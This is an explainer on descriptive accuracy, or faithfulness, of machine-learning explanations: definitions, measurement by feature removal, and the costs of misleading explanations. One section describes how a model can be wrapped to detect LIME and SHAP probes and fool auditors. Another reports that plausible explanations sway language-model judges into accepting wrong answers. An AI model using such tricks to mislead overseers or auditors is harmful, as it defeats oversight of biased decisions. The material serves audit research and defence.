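# Descriptive accuracy: measuring how faithfully an explanation represents the model it explains

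## What descriptive accuracy means

Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an explanation of a machine-learning model captures what the model has learned and does. Training fits a model's parameters, its internal numbers, to example data. A large neural network has too many parameters for anyone to tell from them why a given input led to a given output. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most or a short set of rules that roughly reproduces the model's behaviour, but these explanations can be wrong about the model.

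VulDeePecker, for example, is a neural network that detects security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) includes one piece that the network correctly flagged. The code copies an array of 100 characters into space reserved for 50, causing a buffer overflow. Two methods for explaining the network's output disagree. Integrated gradients puts the weight on `wmemset`, the call that fills the 100-character array. LIME puts it on `memmove`, the call that does the copying, and counts `wmemset` as evidence against a flaw.

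The network receives the code as a sequence of tokens (names, symbols, brackets), and each token is an input *feature*. The network outputs a *score* for each possible label and predicts the label with the highest score. An *attribution* is an explanation that assigns each feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, positive if the feature supported the prediction and negative if it counted against it. Integrated gradients and LIME both produce attributions, and both are *post hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure generates the explanation after training. Integrated gradients is a *white-box* method because it uses the network's internal parameters, while LIME is a *black-box* method because it only submits inputs and looks at the outputs.

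Four attribution methods come up again and again, and Warnecke and colleagues give compact accounts of them. Integrated gradients, a white-box method, moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (often all zeros) to the real input $x$ and adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each feature on the way:

$$r_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

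Layer-wise relevance propagation, also white-box, starts at the output and passes relevance back through the network to the input, keeping the total the same in every layer. LIME, a black-box method, makes many copies of the input with randomly chosen features set to zero, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP does the same with a different weighting, chosen so that the coefficients become Shapley values, which in game theory are fair shares of a payout among players (here, the features).

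The better of the two explanations of the buffer overflow is the one that describes the network more accurately. A programmer would probably pick LIME's, because the overflow happens at the copying call, but that is a judgement about the code. In the token sequence that Warnecke and colleagues print, placeholders replace the numbers, and the 50 and the 100 both appear as `INT0`. The network therefore could not compare the two sizes, so it must have reached the right verdict without using the mismatch that a programmer would point to.

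### The 2019 definition

The term comes from *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which defines a method of interpretation as descriptively accurate to the extent that it "objectively captures the relationships learned" by a model. Strictly, descriptive accuracy is a property of a method, but people also apply the term to single explanations, as in the VulDeePecker case. The difference seems to matter little as long as they don't treat a good score on one prediction as a good score for the method.

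The definition belongs to a framework of three requirements, which Murdoch and colleagues call PDR, for predictive, descriptive and relevant. Someone who uses a model to learn about the world can go wrong because the model approximates the data poorly or because the explanation approximates the model poorly. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model approximates the data, and standard measures of it include the error rate on data held back from training. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the explanation approximates the model. An explanation has *relevancy* if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different explanation of the same genomic model, and all four can be accurate.

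There are two ways to get high descriptive accuracy. One is to train a model so simple that it can serve as its own explanation. The paper's preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), gives the example of a list of if-then rules that estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The list, built from data on 12,586 patients, has seven short rules that a doctor can work through by hand. A simple model may predict less accurately, though, if the real relationships are too complicated for it. The other way is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it post hoc. The explanation then doesn't affect predictive accuracy, but it may misrepresent the model.

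Murdoch and colleagues regard simple models as having consistently high descriptive accuracy. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, however, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify. (NLP is natural language processing, the part of the field that deals with text.) Their example is attention, a component of many language networks that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output. The two positions are compatible for a model like the seven stroke rules, where the explanation leaves nothing out, but they conflict for a large network with one readable component.

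### True accounts of mistaken models

An explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong about the world. In a medical case the preprint retells, researchers trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could give priority to those at most risk. They used a generalized additive model, which adds up separate terms for single features and pairs of features, so they could inspect each term. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, when it actually raises it. The patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

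Suppose, using invented numbers, that this model subtracts 2 points from the risk score when a patient has asthma, and a corrected model adds 2. An attribution of −2 for asthma accurately describes the first model, even though the model is medically wrong, and it lets someone catch the error. If a faulty method gave the same −2 for the corrected model, the attribution would be inaccurate even though the model is right. An attribution of +2 for the first model is perhaps the most troublesome case, because any doctor would agree with it and nobody would look for the error.

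The case also shows that high predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model's terms are right. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, so the mistaken term would have improved the model's score on held-out records of the same kind. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a more general argument. It separates the question of whether an explanation fits the model from the question of whether the model tracks the phenomenon. According to the paper, no combination of answers to these two questions establishes what a scientist usually wants to know, which is whether a feature recovered from the model corresponds to a causal or mechanistic structure in the world.

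*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. Under its principle of "explanation accuracy", an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process of the system. Decision accuracy is whether the output was correct. The NIST principle is broader than the 2019 definition because it applies to AI systems of every kind, and "process" includes design, documentation and information about the data as well as the computation itself.

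Phillips and colleagues also point out that explanations vary in their level of detail, a complication the 2019 definition does not cover. A neuroscientist might explain a new finding at length to a colleague and briefly to an undergraduate, and the brief version can leave things out without being false. The same is true of explanations of a model. Their principle therefore allows for flexible measures of accuracy, which seems sensible but leaves open how much an explanation can omit before it misleads.

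### Accuracy and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg use *faithfulness* for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* for how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that many authors confuse the two or never say which one they are measuring. An explanation can easily have one without the other. For example, if developers train a component to justify a model's decisions using justifications written by people, it learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing in the training ties those reasons to the model's computation.

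An explanation can be correct about the task and still misdescribe the model. The programmer's account of the buffer overflow is an example. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that the true argument for an answer exists independently of how any model arrived at that answer.

People can also give inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. Phillips and colleagues review studies of "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

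Jacovi and Goldberg use this distinction to set rules for testing faithfulness. They argue that researchers should not ask people how good an explanation is. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Researchers also should not compare the explanation with reasons that people wrote down in advance, because those reasons describe what the model should have done, and an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

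Checking whether users do better at their task doesn't measure descriptive accuracy either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights were random.

The argument against human judges is strong for models that nobody understands. It is weaker when a researcher has trained a model on data generated by a known rule, because a person can then compare the explanation with that rule.

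### One property, several names

Descriptive accuracy goes by several names in the literature, and the term is also used for other properties. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions of explanation properties and finds that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The property called robustness in one paper is called stability, or even fidelity, in another. The survey itself treats faithfulness and fidelity as one property, an explanation's ability to capture the model's true decision-making process.

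Jacovi and Goldberg treat descriptive accuracy as a synonym for faithfulness. A footnote in their paper lists the term, citing Murdoch and colleagues, alongside other synonyms such as "accountability", "transparency" and "fidelity".

Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, instead use "descriptive accuracy" only for the match between an explanation and a model's inner working. They use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for how well an explanation reproduces the relation between the model's inputs and outputs. A decision tree that gives the same label as a neural network on 99 per cent of inputs would have high fidelity, even if the network computes nothing that resembles the tree.

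The main question is whether two models that behave identically but work differently should get the same explanation. Suppose one loan model subtracts debts from income. Another does the same, but also adds a number for the applicant's postcode at an early step and subtracts it later, so the outputs agree for every applicant. If only behaviour counts, the second model does not use the postcode, and the attribution for postcode should be zero. The paper that introduced integrated gradients makes this a principle: two networks with equal outputs on all inputs should receive identical attributions. Albini and colleagues call the principle partly questionable, because someone debugging the second model would want to know about the postcode, though they admit that such exact equivalence is unlikely in practice.

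Part of the disagreement seems to come from a misreading. Albini and colleagues describe Murdoch's predictive accuracy as the accuracy of the predictions that *explanations* produce, and so they place fidelity close to it. In the 2019 paper, predictive accuracy is about how well the model fits the data, and how well an explanation imitates the model falls under descriptive accuracy. The contrast between a model's behaviour and its inner working is still worth keeping, since "relationships learned" can mean either. But it is less sharp than it seems, because Albini and colleagues give several formal conditions for descriptive accuracy, and the weakest needs only the model's outputs.

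Warnecke and colleagues use the phrase differently, to mean the model's score for its original prediction after the tester removes the features that the explanation ranks highest. If those features mattered, the score drops. A low "descriptive accuracy" is therefore evidence that the explanation is faithful, which is the reverse of what the words suggest.

From here on, *descriptive accuracy* means how well an explanation captures what the model has learned and does, whether or not the model is right about the world. It covers both behaviour and inner workings, so testing only one of them limits what a test can show. Research on language models usually calls this property *faithfulness*. *Removal score* refers to the number in Warnecke and colleagues' test.

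### Why it is hard to measure

Researchers can measure predictive accuracy by counting a model's mistakes on held-out labelled data. Descriptive accuracy is harder to check because there is normally no list of the true reasons behind a network's outputs. The preprint by Murdoch and colleagues calls it "generally very challenging to measure or quantify".

Researchers often show a few hand-picked explanations that seem reasonable, which Murdoch and colleagues call limited and unfalsifiable evidence. It covers only the examples shown, and a method that fails on all others would look just as good. Choosing explanations that seem reasonable can also exclude accurate ones. In the preprint's example, a husky and wolf classifier had learned to look for snow in the picture and ignored the animals. An accurate explanation highlights the snow, but a researcher selecting for reasonableness might well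 leave it out. As a partial remedy, Murdoch and colleagues suggest simulation studies, in which the researcher generates the training data from a known process and checks whether the explanations recover it.

Even researchers who insist on checking explanations sometimes judge them by whether they match human expectations. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), two of whom also co-wrote the 2019 paper, do this in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*. One of their checks lists the phrases that their method scored highest in a network that classifies film reviews. "Great fun" comes out as positive and "bleak and desperate" as negative, and they count this as evidence for the method. It is some evidence, but only on the assumption that the network relies on such phrases, as a network that classifies reviews well probably does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of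 Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* makes the general point that agreement with outside annotations confirms an explanation only if the model already tracks the world.

Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be measured by degree rather than judged yes or no. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from what the model does. A graded measure could be used to show that a method is faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs.

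No such measure is generally accepted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness an open validation problem because every available test is a proxy with its own assumptions, and the conclusions can change with the task and the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the disagreement to three choices involved in defining a broad class of criteria: which comparisons to run, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. Criteria that differ in these choices can rank the same explanations differently. A claim that one explanation is more faithful than another therefore means little without a named criterion.

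## What a wrong explanation can cost

A wrong explanation of a model can do more harm than no explanation. Someone without an explanation at least knows that they don't understand the model, and may keep testing it. If they accept a wrong explanation, they may stop testing before they find the model's fault.

The evidence for the three steps in this argument is uneven. Researchers have shown in detail that explanation methods can make a faulty model look sound. They have also measured how readily people accept wrong outputs that come with explanations, with mixed results. The claim that people then stop looking for faults has much weaker support.

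### An audit that stops too early

Suppose an auditor examines 100 lending models, 20 of which use a feature that the law forbids, such as gender. The auditor's explanation method reveals the forbidden feature in 70 per cent of the models that use it and never reports it in a model that doesn't. It therefore exposes 14 of the 20 and misses the other 6. If the auditor clears every model in which the method reveals no such feature, 86 models pass, and 6 of them (about 7 per cent) use a forbidden feature.

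A clean explanation is still some evidence, because it lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. Whether the auditor would have done better without the explanation depends on what they would have done instead. Suppose they could also run a slower test that catches 90 per cent of faulty models, again with no false alarms.

| Procedure | Faulty models cleared |
|---|---|
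| No audit | 20 |
| Explanation method alone | 6 |
| Slower test alone, on all 100 models | 2 |
| Explanation method, then the slower test on the 86 models with clean explanations | 0.6 on average |

The bottom row assumes that the slower test works just as well on the 6 models that the explanation method missed. Replacing the slower test with the explanation method triples the number of faulty models that get through, from 2 to 6. If the auditor uses the method only to direct further tests, they can still catch those 6.

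All of this takes for granted that the makers of the models aren't trying to beat the method.

### Hiding a model's bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP submit altered copies of an input to a model, and these copies often don't resemble real data. For example, adding random noise to every value in a court record can produce a defendant with 2.7 prior arrests. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that exploit this difference.

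They imagine a company that wants to use a biased model for decisions about bail or credit, and has to let a regulator query it. The company wraps the biased model $f$ in a larger model $e$, which also contains a harmless model $\psi$ and a detector that distinguishes real records from altered copies:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

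Slack and colleagues made the detector by generating altered copies of the training records and training an ordinary classifier to separate the copies from the originals. Real people get the biased model's decision, while altered copies go to the harmless model. The explanation method mostly queries altered copies, so it gets most of its answers from the harmless model and describes that one.

They tried this on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model decided by race alone in the first two datasets and by gender alone in the loan data. The harmless model used an invented feature unrelated to race in the first two datasets and the loan rate relative to income in the loan data.

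LIME wrongly ranked the harmless feature first, in place of the forbidden one, for every held-out defendant and community and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. In one defendant's explanation, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and that for the irrelevant feature from 0 to 0.42.

SHAP was a little harder to fool. The attack displaced the forbidden feature for all the communities, 84 per cent of the defendants and 85 per cent of the loan applicants. When the harmless model used two irrelevant features, the figures fell to 71 per cent for communities and 67 per cent for defendants. The wrapped model that fooled LIME agreed with the biased model on every held-out record, but the version that fooled SHAP agreed on only 75 to 91 per cent, so it gave some real people the harmless model's decision.

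The attack needs a good detector. When the detector was poor, both LIME and SHAP still ranked race first. The models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses several methods, and doesn't announce them in advance, has a better chance of catching the attack.

Slack and colleagues built these models deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces a model that LIME or SHAP would misdescribe. But because such models can be built, a clean result from either method can't prove that a model is fair when its maker has something to hide. In the audit example, a maker who knows the method could push the detection rate from 70 per cent towards zero. The cleared models would then be faulty almost as often as unaudited models.

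A company may be able to mislead people with a true explanation. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, give the example of a bank that turns down a loan application. The bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request, but not that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both statements are true of the model, and the bank picks the one it prefers. Checking the descriptive accuracy of the bank's explanation would not reveal the omission.

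### Do people accept the answer?

Most experiments on this question measure *overreliance*, which means accepting incorrect output from an AI system. Overreliance shows how closely people look at the explanations they get, though it isn't quite the same as believing a false account of how the system works.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states and randomly assigned them to see a model's diagnostic predictions with or without image-based explanations. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 per cent when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Systematically biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and explanations did not restore their accuracy.

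The explanations in this experiment were true. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed explicitly that the biased models were relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still did badly. This suggests that a true explanation may not be enough to stop a biased model from misleading clinicians, though the experiment doesn't show what a false explanation does. A smaller study, described in the literature review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, had a similar result. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heat map explaining it. Their accuracy went from 82.5 to 87.7 to 88.5 per cent, but the last increase was not statistically significant.

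Other experiments have found that explanations can reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. People will often accept the output if checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, but they should catch more errors if the explanation makes checking much easier.

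To test this, they asked 340 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half saw only the suggestion, and the other half also saw the suggested path highlighted on the maze. On small and medium mazes the highlighting made no difference to overreliance, although the researchers had expected an effect on the medium ones. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 grids, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

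The result depends on the highlighted path going through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, which let anyone who traced the path see the mistake. Readers have no similar way to check an attribution for a lending model, so if it wrongly assigns zero to gender, they can't tell that zero from a correct one.

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* also provides some evidence from a more realistic task, in which people without medical training had to understand radiology reports. When both the participants and the AI had been wrong, the participants' judgements moved to the right answer after they saw the explanations for the AI's wrong predictions. So people can sometimes use an explanation to work out that the prediction is wrong.

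### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the answers of other models, and explanations can also mislead these judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges that take both images and text. The main test set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause errors, with 96 wrong candidate answers and 84 right ones. Each judge saw the image, the question and the candidate answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers varied only the accompanying explanation.

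Without an explanation, the judges rejected an average of 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers, which is already poor. An ordinary justification lowered that rate by 12.7 percentage points, to 29.7 per cent, and a step-by-step rationale lowered it by 13.8 points. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more persuasive than the ordinary justifications. The judges even accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

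The judges also became less likely to reject right answers, with the rate falling from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent for ordinary justifications. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. Let $C$ be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $I$ the share of right answers that it rejects, and let $z$ convert a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

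$$d' = z(C) - z(I), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(C) + z(I)]$$

Here $d'$ is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily. The average rates give a $d'$ of about 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with ordinary justifications, while $c$ falls from about −0.46 to −0.84. The judges became more lenient, and their ability to tell the answers apart hardly changed. The paper's own judge-by-judge calculation shows the same pattern. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the extra right answers the judges accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

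Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The effect seems to depend on the explanation's content. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from other questions made all 14 stricter.

These explanations supported an answer about a picture but did not describe how any model had reached it. The study therefore measures how much plausible text sways a judge, whether or not the text is faithful. It also tested models, and people may behave differently.

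### Does the search end?

Martens and colleagues argue that explanations can create an illusion of accountability that leaves the true reasons for decisions unexamined. They also warn that a company can provide just enough information to discourage further questions, and that a poor explanation could do more harm than an unexplained prediction. These claims are plausible, but the paper supports them with argument and examples. It doesn't measure how often an explanation stops an investigation.

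The experiments on overreliance don't measure this either. They recorded whether participants gave the right answer, and someone can give a wrong answer without having abandoned an investigation. To test this directly, researchers could give auditors a model with a known fault, show some of them a false explanation and the rest no explanation, and count how many further tests each group ran and how often it found the fault.

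If people check only when it seems worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests, an explanation that appears to settle the matter should make them check less. But the same account predicts more checking when mistakes have serious consequences, so professional auditors may be less easily discouraged from checking than people solving mazes for a few dollars.

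There is at least one case in which the lack of an explanation kept researchers cautious. It concerns the pneumonia data from which a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the longer history. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5.)

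The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers risk. The researchers reasoned that if this system had found the pattern, the neural networks surely had too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't find out what other patterns like it the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive care and do well, and a network could then learn to recommend sending them home. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could change the weight.

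In this case, the lack of an explanation served as a warning. A false explanation, such as an attribution that listed age and blood pressure but left out asthma, could have removed that warning. Nobody ran that experiment, so the case supports the argument but doesn't prove it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model, the additive one described earlier, on some of these records and graphed each of its terms. The asthma pattern showed up again. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. An odd graph for heart rate led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal values had been recorded as zero.

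The graph for age had small jumps in risk at 67 and 86. In a footnote, Caruana and colleagues say that they could question such details only because the model was so readable. They assume that other accurate models contain similar jumps that nobody recognises or investigates. This is an assumption, but they made it after seeing several investigations start because they could read a graph.

### The case for readable models

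In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions such as bail and medical treatment should rely on models that people can read directly, not on post hoc explanations. She says a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original model perfectly, people could read it and wouldn't need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and users can't tell when, so they can't trust the explanation or the model.

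Even when an explanation's outputs agree with the model's, the two may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, the explanation wrongly attributed a dependence on race to COMPAS, which is the opposite of the error that Slack and colleagues produced. Outsiders can't inspect COMPAS to check, because it is proprietary.

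A common objection, which Murdoch and colleagues also raise, is that readable models may gain descriptive accuracy but lose predictive accuracy. Rudin says it is a myth that this trade-off is necessary, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the results helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

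COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a list of three rules is about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

Caruana and colleagues provide a useful comparison, because they ran readable and less readable methods on the same hospital data. The figures are AUCs.

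| Method | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single features | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models are at least as accurate as the random forest and the boosted trees, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the readable pneumonia model is also as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. Logistic regression, the simplest method, is less accurate, so it does trade accuracy for readability, but the additive models seem to avoid that trade-off.

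However, a model is harder to read when it has many terms. A doctor could look through all 56 terms of the pneumonia model, but the readmission model has more than 4,000. For that model, Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients, and they admit that six terms don't fully explain the risk. The terms shown are exactly what the model computes, but the selection can leave out a faulty one.

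Rudin's evidence also comes mostly from tabular data. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that today's successful systems often get their performance from opaque internal representations. Rudin grants that readability is much harder to define for images, although she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some high-stakes problem may need a complete black box, but says she hasn't yet encountered such a problem. No three-rule model can match a large language model, so the practical choice is often between an imperfect explanation and none.

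Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong if it covers explanations of single decisions. A statement such as "this application failed because the debts exceeded the income" can be true even though it leaves out most of the model. An explanation with a 10 per cent error rate can also be useful for some purposes, as the audit example shows. Rudin herself mentions a neural network that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the equipment used, and says that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

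Afroogh and colleagues accept Rudin's point that a completely faithful explanation would make the model readable, but they put much of their hope in having qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, without claiming to explain its internals. This avoids false explanations, but it can miss faults that are also present in the test data, such as the asthma pattern.

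Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more expertise and computation to build, and that a company may struggle to charge for one that fits on an index card. She considers a rule banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, and a weaker rule requiring companies to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The weaker rule has much to recommend it, because it would replace a general dispute about the trade-off between accuracy and readability with a figure for each application.

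### How much proof a use requires

Whether a model is good enough depends on what people will do with it. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, and the asthma term is right for that purpose. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know what would happen without that care.

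How accurate an explanation needs to be also depends on its use. A developer who uses attributions to look for bugs can tolerate many wrong ones, because each wastes only an afternoon and the next test will expose it. An auditor who clears models on the strength of a clean explanation needs a much more reliable method. In the invented audit, suppose the auditor wants at most 1 per cent of the cleared models to be faulty. If 20 models in 100 were faulty, the method would have to catch about 96 per cent of them, but the one in the example catches only 70 per cent. If only 2 in 100 were faulty, 70 per cent would be enough. The auditor therefore needs to know how often the method misses this particular fault and roughly how common the fault is. If the makers have a reason to cheat, a miss rate measured on models built honestly isn't enough.

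A method that is accurate on average can also give an individual a wrong explanation. Martens and colleagues mention a credit explanation that cites "employment stability" when the model doesn't use it. An applicant who believes it might stay in a job for years to qualify for a loan. The law may not help much either. Rudin wrote in 2018 that European data protection rules left it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

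## How to measure descriptive accuracy by removing features

To get the removal score, Warnecke and colleagues remove the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, run the same model on what is left, and record its score for the class it originally predicted:

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \dots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, $c$ is the original prediction, and $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the top-ranked features, wherever they occur in the input. $DA$ stands for "descriptive accuracy", although lower values are better. The *removal curve* plots the removal score against $k$, and a steeper fall indicates a better explanation.

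The test follows the class the model predicted, so it needs no labels and works even when the prediction is wrong.

### The procedure

1. Fix the trained model and choose the samples. Record the predicted class and its score for each sample.
2. Run the explanation method on each sample and rank the features, starting with the one that supports the prediction most.
3. Choose a replacement value, which is what the model will see in place of a removed feature. It should be a value that can legally occur in the domain.
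4. Replace the top feature and rerun the model, then replace the top two and rerun it, and so on. The ranking stays as it was in step 2.
5. At each $k$, average the removal scores over all samples to get one curve.
6. Compute the area under the curve.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with random rankings and compare the areas.

Step 3 usually needs the most thought. Warnecke and colleagues set removed features to zero for a detector of malicious PDF files and for one of two Android malware detectors. The other Android detector reads an app's instructions, so they replaced each removed instruction with a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. For VulDeePecker, they replaced the vector representing each removed token with zeros.

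Zero isn't a neutral replacement for some features, such as blood sugar. For tabular data, the benchmark in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses three alternatives: the feature's average, its value in a randomly chosen training record (with the model's output averaged over 100 such draws), and an estimate based on the remaining features. The estimate avoids impossible combinations, such as a patient with anaemia but a normal red-cell measurement.

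*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) removes pixels from an image by setting them to a constant value. It doesn't blur them, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. With text, you can delete a word or character, or replace it with a padding symbol. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) tried both on a network that recognises domain names generated by malware. Deletion also shortens the name, and the network's output depends partly on length. Padding keeps the length but produces names unlike any in its training data. Every replacement value has some such drawback and can distort the result, so the test is worth running with at least two.

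### A worked example

Take a logistic model with four features, weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an intercept of −2. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and the intercept to get a total $t$, and converts $t$ into a probability:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

All four inputs are 1, so the total is $3 + 2 + 1 + 0 - 2 = 4$ and the model gives the positive class a score of 0.982. The replacement value is 0.

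An accurate explanation ranks the features 1, 2, 3, 4. Removing feature 1 lowers the total from 4 to 1 and the score to 0.731. Removing feature 2 as well lowers the total to −1 and the score to 0.269. Removing feature 3 lowers them to −2 and 0.119, and removing feature 4 changes nothing because its weight is zero. If an explanation ranks the features in reverse, removing feature 4 first leaves the total at 4, and removing features 3, 2 and 1 in turn lowers it to 3, 1 and −2.

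| Ranking | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.982 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.417 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.804 |
| Average of all 24 rankings | 0.982 | 0.887 | 0.677 | 0.405 | 0.119 | 0.630 |

The areas come from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The first and last scores count half and the others count in full. Dividing by 4, the number of features, makes the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1. For the accurate ranking this gives

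$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.982 + 0.119}{2} + 0.731 + 0.269 + 0.119\right) \approx 0.417$$

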